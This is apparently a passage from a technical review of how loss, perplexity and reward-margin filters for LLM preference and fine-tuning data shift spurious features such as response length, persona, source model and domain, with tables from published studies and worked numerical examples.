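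Gao and colleagues also printed three pairs at each of three difficulty levels from the Argilla data. In all three of the easiest pairs, the rejected response uses the same childish persona, which giggles and bounces, while the chosen response is plain. The three pairs near the 60th percentile of loss are correctly labelled and involve adding two large numbers, making a logical inference and translating from Japanese to Filipino. The researchers judged two of the three most difficult pairs to be mislabelled. In one of those, the chosen response is written in a childlike voice and the rejected response is the single word "Yes".

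Nine examples are too few to show how common this is, but they fit a simple explanation. If responses in the childish voice are usually rejected in the training data, the scoring models learn to predict that they will be. Pairs in which the voice is rejected then have a low loss, while those in which it is chosen have a high loss. A filter that keeps low-loss pairs removes these exceptions and makes the voice an even better predictor of rejection. That is probably welcome for a silly persona, but with length, the same process would remove pairs in which a short answer rightly beats a long one.

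The prompt in the arithmetic pair asks for equations only, and the chosen response is a bare equation. A loss filter that removes such pairs reduces training in both calculation and following a strict format, so it could affect both skills. The GSM8K results come from models trained on UltraFeedback, so this Argilla example can only illustrate the possibility.

### Results from the most difficult tenth

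Qi and colleagues compared the tenth of the data they selected with a random tenth and with the full data. They trained reward models on four datasets, one of human preferences (SHP) and three synthetic, and measured accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of test pairs divided into categories. The method's effects differed most in reasoning and Chat-Hard, a set of harder chat comparisons.

| Dataset | Reasoning: all pairs | Reasoning: random tenth | Reasoning: smallest-gap tenth | Chat-Hard: all pairs | Chat-Hard: random tenth | Chat-Hard: smallest-gap tenth |
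|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 0.5624 | 0.5592 | 0.5531 | 0.6039 | 0.5155 | 0.6342 |
| Skywork | 0.8350 | 0.6339 | 0.6138 | 0.6885 | 0.6425 | 0.7785 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.7056 | 0.6886 | 0.6904 | 0.6029 | 0.5983 | 0.6425 |
| RLHFlow | 0.7723 | 0.7558 | 0.6985 | 0.7127 | 0.6938 | 0.7098 |

On Skywork, most of the drop in reasoning accuracy after selection by gap comes from using less data. Accuracy fell from 0.8350 to 0.6138 with selection by gap and to 0.6339 with a random tenth of the data, so about 91% of the drop occurs without any difficulty criterion. The remaining difference of 0.02 could be an effect of the criterion or ordinary variation between training runs.

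The result is the opposite on RLHFlow. Using a random tenth of the pairs lowered reasoning accuracy by only 0.017, and using the tenth with the smallest gaps lowered it by a further 0.057, so the choice of pairs accounts for most of the drop. In both cases, the criterion would have seemed responsible if the filtered data had been compared only with the full data.

Comparison with a random subset also helps separate the effect of selecting pairs from the effect of using fewer of them. When Qi and colleagues used the Skywork data for DPO, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 18.13% with all pairs, 19.60% with a random tenth and 20.56% with the tenth that had the smallest gaps. The random tenth therefore achieved more than half of the smallest-gap tenth's improvement over full training.

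The selection favoured longer text. Chosen responses in Skywork averaged 2,057 tokens in the full dataset and 2,198 in the selected tenth, while rejected responses averaged 2,337 and 2,506. Both became about 7% longer. Chosen responses were on average 280 tokens shorter than rejected ones in the full dataset and 308 shorter in the selected tenth, a difference of about 12% each time. On these averages, the filter affected the frequency of long responses much more than the relationship between length and the label. The averages don't show how often the chosen response is the longer of the pair, and that share may have changed differently.

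In the first of two tests of whether length explains their results, Qi and colleagues trained a reward model on the longest tenth of the Skywork pairs. Its total RewardBench accuracy was 0.7302, compared with 0.7189 for a random tenth and 0.7588 for the smallest-gap tenth. Choosing the longest pairs therefore gave 28% of the improvement over random selection that choosing the smallest-gap pairs gave, so length alone doesn't account for the method's performance. Training on the full dataset gave the highest accuracy, 0.7812.

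In the second test, Qi and colleagues computed the gap from length-normalised implicit rewards. Accuracy fell from 0.7588 to 0.7416, with lower scores in every category, but stayed above the random result. They suggest that longer responses carry more reward signal and that normalisation may select short responses containing a few improbable tokens. Both tests measure only benchmark accuracy, so a developer worried about length bias would need to test separately whether the resulting reward model gives higher scores to longer answers of equal quality.

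Qi and colleagues also report that their method outperformed Selective DPO, but this is weak evidence against keeping easy pairs. They describe Selective DPO as combining a large policy margin with low reward-model uncertainty, which doesn't match Gao and colleagues' procedure, and they kept only 10% of the data with it instead of 50%.

### Why easy examples tend to carry the spurious feature

A model trained on biased data learns the bias along with everything else, and its loss is then lower on examples that follow the bias. Suppose the chosen response is longer in 60% of a pool. A scoring model that has learned this adds $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405$ to the margin when the chosen response is longer, and subtracts 0.405 when it is shorter. Let all other influences on the margin be independent of length and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Sorting the pairs by margin gives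 the following:

| Pairs kept | Chosen response is longer |
|---|---|
| All | 60% |
| Easiest half | 75% |
| Middle half | 61% |
| Most difficult half | 45% |
| Most difficult tenth | 26% |

In this example, keeping easy pairs strengthens the link between length and the label, and keeping the most difficult tenth reverses it. Scoring only held-out pairs does not prevent this, because both random halves contain the same bias. An external scoring model, such as the one Qi and colleagues used, introduces the biases of its own training data instead.

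*The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this mechanism in classification, more directly than any study has tested it in preference pairs. A coreset is a small subset of training data chosen to stand in for the whole. The researchers selected coresets from eight image datasets and two text datasets, each with a known spurious feature. For every combination of class and feature, they computed the bias ratio, $P(\text{feature} \mid \text{label})/P(\text{feature})$, and called the highest ratio in a dataset its bias level.

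One of these datasets, Urbancars-C, contains images of urban and country cars, each with an object typical of the city or the countryside. In 95% of the images, the object matches the type of car. Dharmasiri and colleagues trained a classifier on the full dataset and scored each image by the distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, a measure called EL2N. Keeping the most difficult 10% of images, those with the highest scores, gave a bias level of 1.54, compared with 1.92 for a random 10% and 2.0 for the easiest 10%.

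If the two classes are equal in size and the pattern is symmetric, the share of images whose object matches the car is half the bias level. The maximum bias level for two equal classes is 2.0. On these assumptions, about 4% of the random subset and 23% of the difficult subset would be exceptions, but practically none of the easy subset. A classifier trained on the easy subset would therefore have practically no examples showing that the object and the car can differ.

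The effect depends on how a filter measures difficulty. Dharmasiri and colleagues also scored images by their distance from the nearest cluster centre in a pretrained model's representation. With these scores, every selection rule gave a bias level of 1.92 or 1.93 on Urbancars-C, almost the same as random selection. The scores did not come from a classifier trained on the biased labels, so they contained little information about which images were exceptions.

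### When difficult selection fails

A lower bias level should help a classifier on the exceptions. Dharmasiri and colleagues measured this with worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of class and feature that the classifier gets wrong most often. The table gives their results (in per cent) for EL2N scores on five of the ten datasets.

| Dataset | Random, 40% kept | Difficult, 40% kept | Easy, 40% kept | Random, 10% kept | Difficult, 10% kept | Easy, 10% kept |
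|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2 | 74.6 | 30.2 | 40.5 | 68.5 | 29.1 |
| Urbancars-C | 52.0 | 54.0 | 49.6 | 48.8 | 53.6 | 47.6 |
| Metashift | 73.8 | 78.5 | 58.6 | 58.5 | 11.4 | 54.5 |
| CivilComments | 77.4 | 63.0 | 43.2 | 77.9 | 5.0 | 34.8 |
| CelebA hair | 58.9 | 38.3 | 79.0 | 75.6 | 41.7 | 70.2 |

Waterbirds fits the expected pattern best. The task is to tell land birds from water birds, and the spurious feature is the background. After training on only the easiest 40% of images, the classifier still had an average accuracy of 95.2%, but its accuracy on the worst group was only 30.2%. A filter can therefore remove the examples a model needs for unusual cases while average accuracy stays high.

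The main counterexample is CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled toxic or neutral. Its spurious feature is a mention of a group such as women or Muslims, which is more common in toxic comments. Difficult selection lowered the bias level there too, but it gave lower worst-group accuracy than random selection at both sizes. On CelebA hair, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the spurious feature is gender, the ranking reversed at 40%, and easy selection did much better than difficult selection.

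When only a small share of the data is kept, selecting the most difficult examples can fail on every group. A classifier trained on the most difficult 10% of CivilComments had an average accuracy of 10.0%, while guessing between the two classes would achieve 50%. Accuracy that low means the classifier learned something close to the reverse of the true rule, as would happen if most of the kept labels contradicted the plain reading of the text. On Urbancars-C, difficult selection still beat random selection with 10% of the data kept, but with 5% kept its worst-group accuracy fell to 27.2%, compared with 44.4% for a random subset.

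Dharmasiri and colleagues tested whether the number of exceptions or their difficulty was responsible. They built subsets of Waterbirds and Urbancars-C with identical numbers from each group, varying only whether they took the easiest, the most difficult or random members. Although the subsets were equally biased, taking the most difficult members gave worst-group accuracy similar to or lower than taking random ones. Leaving out the images with the top 3% of scores, which are the most likely to be mislabelled or very unusual, made the coresets slightly more biased but improved worst-group accuracy in several of the cases where it had collapsed.

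These results are about classifiers, and in tests by Qi and colleagues, training on the most difficult tenth of preference pairs did not cause a collapse. On SHP, however, total RewardBench accuracy fell from 0.7056 when their method kept 10% of the pairs to 0.6283 when it kept 5%. They report no result for a random 5%, so the drop could come from the smaller dataset, the concentration of very difficult pairs, or both.

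Pang and colleagues divided UltraFeedback's preference pairs into three groups by the difference between the two responses' ratings, sampled 5,000 pairs from each group, and trained Llama-3-8B on each sample with DPO. Pairs with large differences gave the best results and pairs with small differences the worst, on both the ordinary and the length-controlled win rate. This shows that difficult pairs are not always the most useful when the number of pairs is fixed, though it doesn't contradict Qi and colleagues outright, because rating differences are not model losses.

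Difficult pairs may still be useful without their rejected responses. Pang and colleagues applied DPO to the easier pairs, then trained the model to imitate only the chosen responses of the 7,387 most difficult pairs. Llama-3-8B reached a length-controlled win rate of 14.42%, compared with 9.37% after DPO on all pairs. This method keeps the topics and skills of the difficult pairs in the training data but loses the comparison between the two responses in each pair.

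### Keeping the middle

Zhang and colleagues' results suggest avoiding both extremes. They estimated how much each training pair would reduce a model's loss on validation pairs, and divided 5,000 pairs into thirds by this estimate. Further training on the lowest third increased loss on new pairs. The middle third reduced that loss steadily, while the highest third reduced it at first and then increased it, a sign of overfitting.

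Because the estimate takes a lot of compute, the practical filter uses two scores that take less. The first is the implicit reward margin, and the second is the difference between the pair's loss under the current model and its loss under a copy trained on the validation pairs. The filter keeps a pair only if both scores fall in a middle range. With 64% of the data kept, Llama-3.1-8B had a length-controlled win rate of 87.1% on AlpacaEval, compared with 75.9% for a random 64%. Training on the removed pairs gave 61.2%, though that set was also smaller.

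Some recipes trim the extremes much more lightly. *P²-DPO* (2026) starts with 5,733 pairs and keeps those whose log-probability margin under the reference model is in the central 95%. Even this light filter can remove a rare kind of pair if it is concentrated at either extreme.

In the length example above, keeping the middle half left the share of longer chosen responses almost unchanged, at 61%. But if a scoring model has learned a strong preference for length, pairs with short chosen responses can fall mostly in the low tail, where a middle filter will remove them.

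The studies disagree about whether one model's ranking suits another. Qi and colleagues scored Skywork with models from three families, and the selected data gave similar total accuracies, between 0.7485 and 0.7588. Zhang and colleagues found that selections overlapped less between model families than within one, and concluded that a pair can help one model and harm another. Gao and colleagues found that a 7B model gained somewhat less from a ranking made by 3B models than from its own. Reusing a ranking saves computation, but similar benchmark scores can come from quite different sets of pairs, so a developer should measure the selection shift again whenever the scoring model changes.

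## Choosing responses by perplexity

A perplexity filter scores each response separately, by how well a language model predicts its text, whereas a loss filter compares the two responses in a pair. The perplexity filter therefore needs neither a preference label nor a reward model. Predictable text is often fluent and relevant, but the score also depends on how the text is divided into sentences and which model wrote it.

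### Summed and averaged log probability

For a response of $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$, with $y_{<t}$ standing for the tokens before token $y_t$, the summed log probability $S$, the average $A$ and the perplexity are

$$S = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad A = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{-A}$$

Log probabilities are never above zero, so adding tokens can't raise their sum, and ranking by the sum favours short responses. Dividing by the number of tokens, $T$, removes that penalty, but any added token that is more predictable than the current average then raises the average, so predictable filler improves the score. *SimPER* (2025) describes a preference training method that raises the inverse of perplexity, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, for chosen responses and lowers it for rejected ones.

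The two scores can rank the same texts in opposite orders. In *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) list token log probabilities for sentences from mathematical solutions. The eight tokens of "But again, only some cases are covered" have log probabilities of −6.69, −4.38, −2.46, −0.96, −1.29, −0.81, −0.11 and −0.53. Another sentence also begins with "But again" but has 67 tokens.

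| | Short sentence | Long sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 8 | 67 |
| Log probability of the first token | −6.69 | −5.48 |
| Summed log probability | −17.2 | −27.5 |
| Average log probability | −2.15 | −0.41 |
| Perplexity | 8.6 | 1.5 |
| Average without the first token | −1.51 | −0.33 |

The short sentence scores better than the long one by sum but worse by average. Both sentences start with an improbable word, but that word accounts for 0.84 of the short sentence's average of 2.15 and only 0.08 of the long sentence's 0.41. Leaving out the first word closes about a third of the gap between the averages. Most of the rest comes from the next two tokens, which are also hard to predict and count for more in a shorter sentence's average.

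### Step-length confounding

Wang and colleagues found that this dilution can determine which responses a filter keeps. They studied fine-tuning data, which trains a model to imitate single responses, so their results apply to preference pairs only by analogy.

Four reasoning models each wrote five responses to each of 800 mathematical problems, for a total of 16,000. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, scored the responses, and the filter kept the five best-scoring of the twenty for each problem. Each model had been sampled until it had five correct answers, with a few near misses added on the hardest problems, so the filter rarely chose between right and wrong answers.

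The selected responses had longer reasoning steps, measured in tokens per sentence, than the unselected responses, whose steps averaged about 30 tokens. The same pattern appeared when the researchers selected by the lowest entropy of the scoring model's predictions, or by an average that used only the preceding few steps as context. It also appeared when they split responses into steps at paragraph breaks, and on a second set of 10,000 problems with two other scoring models.

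The researchers trace the pattern to the first token of each step. A solution can continue in many directions at that point, so the token is hard to predict. Suppose that every step has $L$ tokens, that the first has log probability $a$, and that each of the others has log probability $b$. The average over the whole response is then

$$A = b + \frac{a-b}{L}$$

With $a = -6$ and $b = -0.3$, the average is −0.87 for 10-token steps, −0.49 for 30-token steps and −0.40 for 60-token steps. The total length $T$ does not appear in the formula. Merging short sentences into long ones would improve the score without changing the reasoning.

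To measure the effect, Wang and colleagues regressed average log probability on the share of tokens that begin a step, with separate terms for how predictable the first tokens and the other tokens were. They estimate that shortening steps from 20 tokens to 10, which raises that share from 5% to 10%, lowers the average log probability as much as cutting every token's probability by 3.3%. For responses from gpt-oss-120b, the source model with the largest effect, the equivalent cut is 6.2%. The formula above would give about 25%, so typical first tokens may be less surprising than those in the printed sentences. Leaving first tokens out of the average made the step lengths of selected and unselected responses much more similar, which supports the explanation. The researchers also propose a correction based on the regression.

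### Why the selected responses were shorter overall

The selected responses averaged about 9,800 tokens in total and the unselected ones about 15,400. Yet Wang and colleagues also found that average log probability rises with total length, because tokens near the end of a response are easier to predict.

Both can be true because the rise with length occurs within each source model's responses, while the filter compares responses from all four models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B wrote the longest steps. When the researchers grouped responses by length, its lowest group average for step length was above the highest of any other model. Each model supplied five of the twenty candidates, so a filter that keeps five can take most of them from one model. If that model's responses are shorter, as the averages suggest, the kept responses are shorter on average.

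Suppose model A's responses score −0.40 at 8,000 tokens and −0.38 at 12,000, while model B's score −0.55 at 12,000 and −0.50 at 20,000. Longer responses score higher within each model, but the top half contains only A's responses, which are shorter on average. The filter has mainly changed which model the data comes from, but someone who checked only overall length might conclude that it favours short responses.

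The selection also produced a worse model. The table shows the percentage accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base on two mathematics benchmarks after fine-tuning on 4,000 responses chosen in different ways.

| Responses kept | MATH500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average log probability | 59.40 | 15.83 |
| Shortest | 71.20 | 20.83 |
| Random, drawn evenly from the four models | 73.20 | 24.16 |
| Longest | 77.80 | 26.66 |

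Keeping the shortest responses lowered the MATH500 score by 2 points relative to random choice, while keeping the most predictable ones lowered it by nearly 14. Short total length therefore explains little of the larger drop, which Wang and colleagues blame on heavy reliance on a single source model.

### Instruction-following difficulty

Some filters use perplexity to measure how much the prompt helps a model predict the response. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, introduced instruction-following difficulty (IFD) for fine-tuning data. It divides the average loss on the response with the prompt by the average loss without it:

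$$\text{IFD}(x,y) = \frac{-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

Average loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so IFD is a ratio of log perplexities. If the prompt lowers the perplexity of a response from 8 to 4, IFD is log 4 / log 8 = 0.67, while the ratio of the perplexities themselves is 0.5.

An IFD above 1 means that the prompt makes the response harder to predict, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the two don't match. They discard those examples and keep the highest-scoring of the rest, because they think these teach the model most about following instructions. In a human evaluation, a model trained on 5% of the Alpaca instruction dataset, selected this way, won 49 of 100 comparisons with a model trained on all of it and lost 26. Selecting low-scoring examples worked worse than selecting at random. *Quality over Quantity*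 (2026) applies the same cut-off to examples of Verilog, a hardware description language.

The formula gives a reason to expect high-IFD responses to be long. The prompt lowers the loss most at the start of a response, because later on the response's own earlier text supplies much of the same context. Suppose the prompt cuts the loss from 4 to 2 on each of the first 20 tokens, and the loss on every later token is 1 with or without it. IFD is then 0.50 for a 20-token response, 0.75 for 100 tokens and 0.91 for 400 tokens, although the prompt is equally informative in all three cases.

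*ProDS* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scores fine-tuning examples by whether training on them would move a model towards the responses preferred in a target task. The top 5% of Alpaca examples by ProDS score had shorter responses than the top 5% by IFD. This compares only the two filters, so it doesn't show whether IFD selected unusually long responses, ProDS selected unusually short ones, or both.

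The target task may explain part of the difference, since the responses GPT-4 preferred on that task were 7% shorter than those it rejected. But length had little effect on the trained model. Its performance barely changed when Guo and colleagues rebuilt the 5% subset with responses as long as possible and a similar range of content.

Research on preference learning also uses IFD. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) reports that rewriting instructions raised the mean IFD from 0.64 to 0.68, and concludes that rewriting did not make the data easier. This conclusion is justified only if the responses did not get longer.

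### Perplexity in preference pairs

There is little direct evidence on preference pairs. Qi and colleagues point out that most selection methods target instruction data. The few studies that apply perplexity to chosen and rejected responses mainly report training results and include little information on how length or authorship changed.

Perplexity can predict the preference label even before filtering. *ABC Align* (2024) reports that chosen responses in UltraFeedback had an average perplexity of 6.23 under Llama-3-8B, compared with 7.49 for rejected ones. Under Mistral-7B, the averages were 6.83 and 11.76. A filter that requires the chosen response to have the lower perplexity would strengthen this correlation by an amount that depends on the scoring model.

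The effect also depends on which responses the filter checks. *LLM Post-Training* (2025), a survey, describes a filter for DPO data that keeps responses whose perplexity is below the 95th percentile of the model's own responses. Suppose 1,000 pairs each contain one response from the model in training and one from another model, and each model wins half of them. Suppose also that 95% of the training model's responses fall below this cutoff, along with 80% of the other model's chosen responses and 50% of its rejected ones.

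- If the filter checks only chosen responses, it keeps 475 pairs that the model's own response wins and 400 that it loses. Its share of wins rises from 50% to 54%.
- If the filter checks both responses, it keeps about 238 pairs that the model's own response wins and 380 that it loses. Its share of wins falls to 38%.

In the second case, a filter meant to keep the data close to the model's own writing leaves pairs in which that writing is usually the rejected response.

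A very lenient cap on perplexity can introduce little spurious correlation. In *P²-DPO*, the model generated its own pairs, and the two responses had average perplexities of 1.76 and 1.79. The developers based their cap on the 99.9th percentile, which was 2.48, so it could remove only a handful of pairs.

The most developed method for pairs uses perplexity to find wrong labels. In *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, Kong, Xu and colleagues subtract the log perplexity of the rejected response from that of the chosen one. When they used a model without preference training, the differences centred on zero and could not separate correct labels from reversed ones. They therefore trained the scoring model on about 50 reliably labelled pairs, repeatedly added the pairs it scored most clearly to the training data, and finally reversed the labels that looked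 wrong. On a dialogue dataset with 40% of its labels reversed, this raised the accuracy of a DPO-trained Llama 2 7B from 53.15% to 94.92%.

Kong and colleagues reversed labels at random, so their tests don't show how the method handles errors related to length or style. Their formula could also introduce a length effect, because it computes perplexity over the prompt and response together. Suppose a 100-token prompt has an average log probability of −2, and two responses of 50 and 200 tokens both average −1. The combined averages are −1.67 and −1.33, so the longer response looks more predictable only because the prompt makes up less of the text. Pairs in which the chosen response is the shorter one would then look more likely to be mislabelled. Computing perplexity over the response alone avoids this.

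Perplexity can also change a pair's influence on training without removing the pair. *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024) subtracts the absolute difference between the two responses' average losses from the reward margin. Pairs with a large difference need a larger reward margin to reach the same training loss. This happens even when the rejected response is the more predictable one, because the difference is absolute.

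### Text from the scoring model's own family

A model's own writing is usually easy for it to predict, and *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found lower perplexity for models' own outputs. It also found that most of the models tested, when acting as judges, favoured low-perplexity responses more than humans did, whether or not the judge had written them. *Rectify Evaluation Preference* (2025) found that models checking mathematical solutions were more likely to call a solution wrong when its perplexity was high.

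More recent work suggests that perplexity explains only part of judges' preferences. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which compares answers in different languages, the correlation between a judge's preference and the difference in log perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4. The judge still favoured English over Chinese answers when the perplexity difference was the same. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) links self-preference more to response length and a judge's ability to recognise its own output than to perplexity.

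The same study reports that Gemma judges overrated other Gemma models on medical conversations, especially the small Gemma-4B. Shared family is a weak explanation, because two Qwen judges overrated Gemma-4B by similar amounts. Relative to each judge's average leniency, the Qwen judges overrated it by 4.1 and 4.9 points out of 100, and the two larger Gemma judges by 3.1 and 4.4. Llama judges showed no strong preference for their own family.

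These studies concern judges, whereas a perplexity filter acts on predictability directly, so any tendency of related models to write alike would affect it more simply. Wang and colleagues' results offer a rough check of whether related models benefit, because their scorer was a Qwen model and three of the four source models were Qwen models or built on one. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored far above Qwen3-32B, which belongs to the scorer's own generation, so step length seems to have mattered more than family in this case. A developer who mixes responses from several models should therefore count how many of each model's responses pass the filter rather than assume that related models will benefit.

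### Genres and domains in pretraining text

Perplexity filters have been used for longer in pretraining, where they also change the kinds of text that remain. In *CCNet*, Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019) scored web pages with a simple language model trained on Wikipedia and divided each language's pages into three equal parts by score. Pages with lower perplexity were of higher quality on average. Word representations trained on the low-perplexity third of the English pages scored 77.9 on an analogy test, compared with 62.0 for the high-perplexity third.

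The high-perplexity third contained lists of keywords, but also valid text whose vocabulary was unlike Wikipedia's, such as conversational blog comments and forums full of jargon. Writing in a dialect rare on Wikipedia would probably score badly for the same reason. Wenzek and colleagues did not delete pages by score, because some of this text could be useful. They also set separate thresholds for each language, because the distribution of scores varied with the amount of Wikipedia text available to train the scoring model.

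In the later paper *Perplexed by Perplexity*, Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on a random part of each dataset and used it to measure the perplexity of the rest. Keeping the half with the highest perplexity worked best for the Pile, a mixture of 22 sources, while keeping the middle half worked best for Dolma, which is mostly web text.

Filtering the Pile nearly doubled the shares of two general web sources and cut those of PubMed Central, ArXiv and GitHub to a third or less of their original values. Because the filter kept half the data overall, it must have kept nearly all of the web text and at most about 17% of the scientific papers and code. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered Pile averaged 20.67 across 33 tasks, compared with 18.63 for one trained on the unfiltered Pile, but its score on symbolic problem solving fell from 4.88 to 2.91. The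 loss of code and papers may have contributed to this drop, though Ankner and colleagues left the effect on related tasks to future work.

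## Choosing pairs by reward margin

A margin filter keeps a preference pair when a scoring model rates the chosen response well above the rejected one. The scores come from either an external reward model or the implicit rewards of a DPO-trained model. Rewards are meant to measure quality, unlike perplexity, which measures only how predictable a response is. A large margin should therefore indicate a clear preference, but rewards also depend on length, lists and a confident tone, so keeping the pairs with the largest margins also selects for those features.

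### Filtering pairs and building pairs

Developers use margins in two ways. They can score the pairs they already have and keep those with the largest margins. They can also sample several responses to a prompt, label the highest-scoring one chosen and the lowest-scoring one rejected, and ignore the rest.

Pairing the best- and worst-scoring responses to a prompt turns a weak preference for longer responses into a strong one. Suppose that score and length are jointly normal among responses to the same prompt, with a correlation of 0.3. The average length gap within a pair is then 0.3 times the average score gap, with both measured in standard deviations. Sampling more responses widens the score gap, and the length gap grows in proportion.

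| Responses sampled | Mean score gap | Mean length gap | Chosen response is longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.34 | 60% |
| 5 | 2.33 | 0.70 | 69% |
| 12 | 3.26 | 0.98 | 76% |
| 16 | 3.53 | 1.06 | 78% |

Filtering existing pairs has a similar effect. If the margin and the length gap have a correlation of 0.3, and the chosen response is longer in half of all pairs, it is longer in 71% of the pairs in the top tenth by margin. Some developers build pairs from several responses and then filter them. With five responses per prompt, keeping only the quarter of these pairs with the largest margins raises the mean length gap from 0.70 to about 1.0.

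The same happens with features that a response either has or lacks. Suppose half of all responses sound confident, and confidence adds half a standard deviation to the score. If a developer samples two responses and labels them by score, a confident response beats a hesitant one in 32% of pairs and loses to one in 18%. If the developer instead samples sixteen responses and pairs the best with the worst, these shares become about 50% and 8%.

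### The argument for large margins

In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical reason to prefer large margins. They model the reward as a weighted sum of a response's features, with true weights $\omega^*$. A label favours the better response with probability $\sigma(m + \zeta)$, where $m$ is the true margin and $\zeta$ is an error. A model trained on many such labels learns the average of this probability over all errors, which is closer to 50% than $\sigma(m)$ when the errors are small compared with the margin.

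For example, suppose the true margin is 2, which corresponds to an 88% preference, and an error adds or subtracts 2 with equal probability. The average preference is then (98% + 50%)/2 = 74%, which corresponds to a margin of only 1.05. The learned weights therefore shrink towards zero. If the errors were large enough, the labels would be coin flips and the best weights would all be zero.

Selecting pairs with large margins counteracts this shrinkage in two ways. An error is less likely to reverse a large margin, so fewer of the kept labels are wrong. A pair is also more likely to show a large margin when its error is positive, so the kept preferences look stronger than they are. Deng and colleagues call the second effect inflation and expect it to offset some of the shrinkage.

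One assumption of the argument is that errors are unrelated to the features of the responses. If part of the error comes from a scorer's preference for longer responses, selecting pairs with positive errors also selects pairs whose chosen response is longer. The selection then inflates the weight on length as well as the weights on quality.

Inflation also has no natural limit, because when a model can rank every kept pair correctly, scaling up its weights always lowers the loss. Deng and colleagues therefore call regularisation or early stopping indispensable. In one test they trained on 6,000 large-margin pairs with a weak drift penalty, $\beta = 0.01$. The models sometimes produced repeated or chaotic tokens, and their win rates fell by more than 10 points. Lowering the learning rate or stopping after one pass through the data prevented this.

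### Combining several margins

Deng and colleagues' filter, BeeS (Bayesian Aggregation for Preference data Selection), combines margins from different scorers:

1. Train a small model with DPO on 2,000 random pairs from the pool.
2. Compute two margins for every pair, one from the small model's implicit rewards and one from an external reward model.
3. Turn each margin $m_i$ into a probability $p_i$ that the label is correct, by placing it on a scale from a lower limit $L$ to an upper limit $U$. Margins outside the limits count as 0 or 1.
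4. Combine the probabilities and keep the pairs with the highest result.

For two margins, the combined probability is

$$P = \frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}, \qquad p_i = \frac{\min(\max(m_i, L), U) - L}{U - L}$$

The researchers set $L$ to −2 and chose $U$ from the data. If $U$ is 8, two margins of 6 each become 0.8 and combine to 0.94. Margins of 6 and 0 combine to 0.5, and margins of 6 and −1 combine to 0.31. So a low margin from either scorer usually keeps a pair from being selected.

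The filter was tested by training Llama-3-8B on 6,000 UltraFeedback pairs, about 10% of the dataset. The external scorer was a Skywork reward model. The table gives length-controlled and raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent.

| Training pairs | Base model: length-controlled | Base model: raw | Instruct model: length-controlled | Instruct model: raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 9.61 | 6.69 | 22.92 | 22.57 |
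| Random tenth | 12.33 | 10.96 | 22.74 | 24.59 |
| Largest external margins | 16.61 | 14.81 | 26.28 | 25.24 |
| Largest implicit margins | 19.33 | 17.80 | 29.71 | 29.44 |
| BeeS | 19.53 | 19.09 | 30.03 | 30.46 |
| All pairs | 17.32 | 15.30 | 28.64 | 26.54 |

Deng and colleagues ran each setting once, so the difference between BeeS and implicit margins alone could be due to chance. The advantage over random selection is much larger. They repeated the test on a version of UltraFeedback with pairs built from the best and worst of five responses. Averaged over the four combinations of model and dataset, BeeS beat full training by 3.8 points on the raw win rate and 2.4 after length correction. It beat training on a random tenth of the pairs by 7.3 points before the correction and 7.4 after. The win rates therefore don't show whether BeeS gained from longer answers.

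Selecting pairs by a single margin was less reliable across tasks. Deng and colleagues trained a 3B model to summarise Reddit posts, using 2,000 pairs per method. Its win rate was 46.5% with random pairs, 66.25% with the largest external margins, 30.75% with the largest implicit margins and 83.25% with BeeS. The judge's instructions said that a good summary is concise. If implicit rewards were higher for longer responses, that could explain why selecting by implicit margin did worse than random selection here but well on AlpacaEval, although the researchers did not test this.

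### Which pairs survive

External and implicit margins correlate only weakly. On UltraFeedback, Deng and colleagues found that pairs with large implicit margins had a wide range of external margins, some strongly negative. They saw the same pattern on four other datasets. However, implicit margins from 1B and 3B models agreed closely with each other.

The choice of scorer therefore largely determines which pairs remain. If two scorers' margins are independent, only 10% of the pairs in one scorer's top tenth are also in the other's. With a correlation of 0.3, the overlap is about 22%. Two developers could both report keeping the 10% of UltraFeedback with the largest margins and have mostly different data.

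Best-against-worst pairs also depend on the reward model used to choose them. When Deng and colleagues rescored such pairs with a second external reward model of similar benchmark accuracy, many had ambiguous margins. The top-scoring response ranks first partly because of its quality and partly because of the first model's errors, which the second model may not share.

Combining scorers reduces errors they don't share, but it can strengthen a bias they have in common. Suppose each scorer's margin is $Q + 0.5L$ plus independent random error, where the quality gap $Q$, the length gap $L$ and the error all have a standard deviation of 1. For simplicity, we combine the scorers by averaging their margins with equal weights.

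| Margin used to keep the top 10% | Chosen response is longer |
|---|---|
| One scorer | 73% |
| Average of two scorers with the same taste for length | 76% |
| Average of one such scorer and one with no taste for length | 64% |

Averaging two scorers cancels part of the random error but leaves the length bias unchanged, so length accounts for a larger share of the remaining error. The BeeS formula has the same weakness, because it assumes the scorers are independent once the true preference is known. A second scorer reduces length bias only if it has less of it than the first, and a weak correlation between their margins doesn't establish that.

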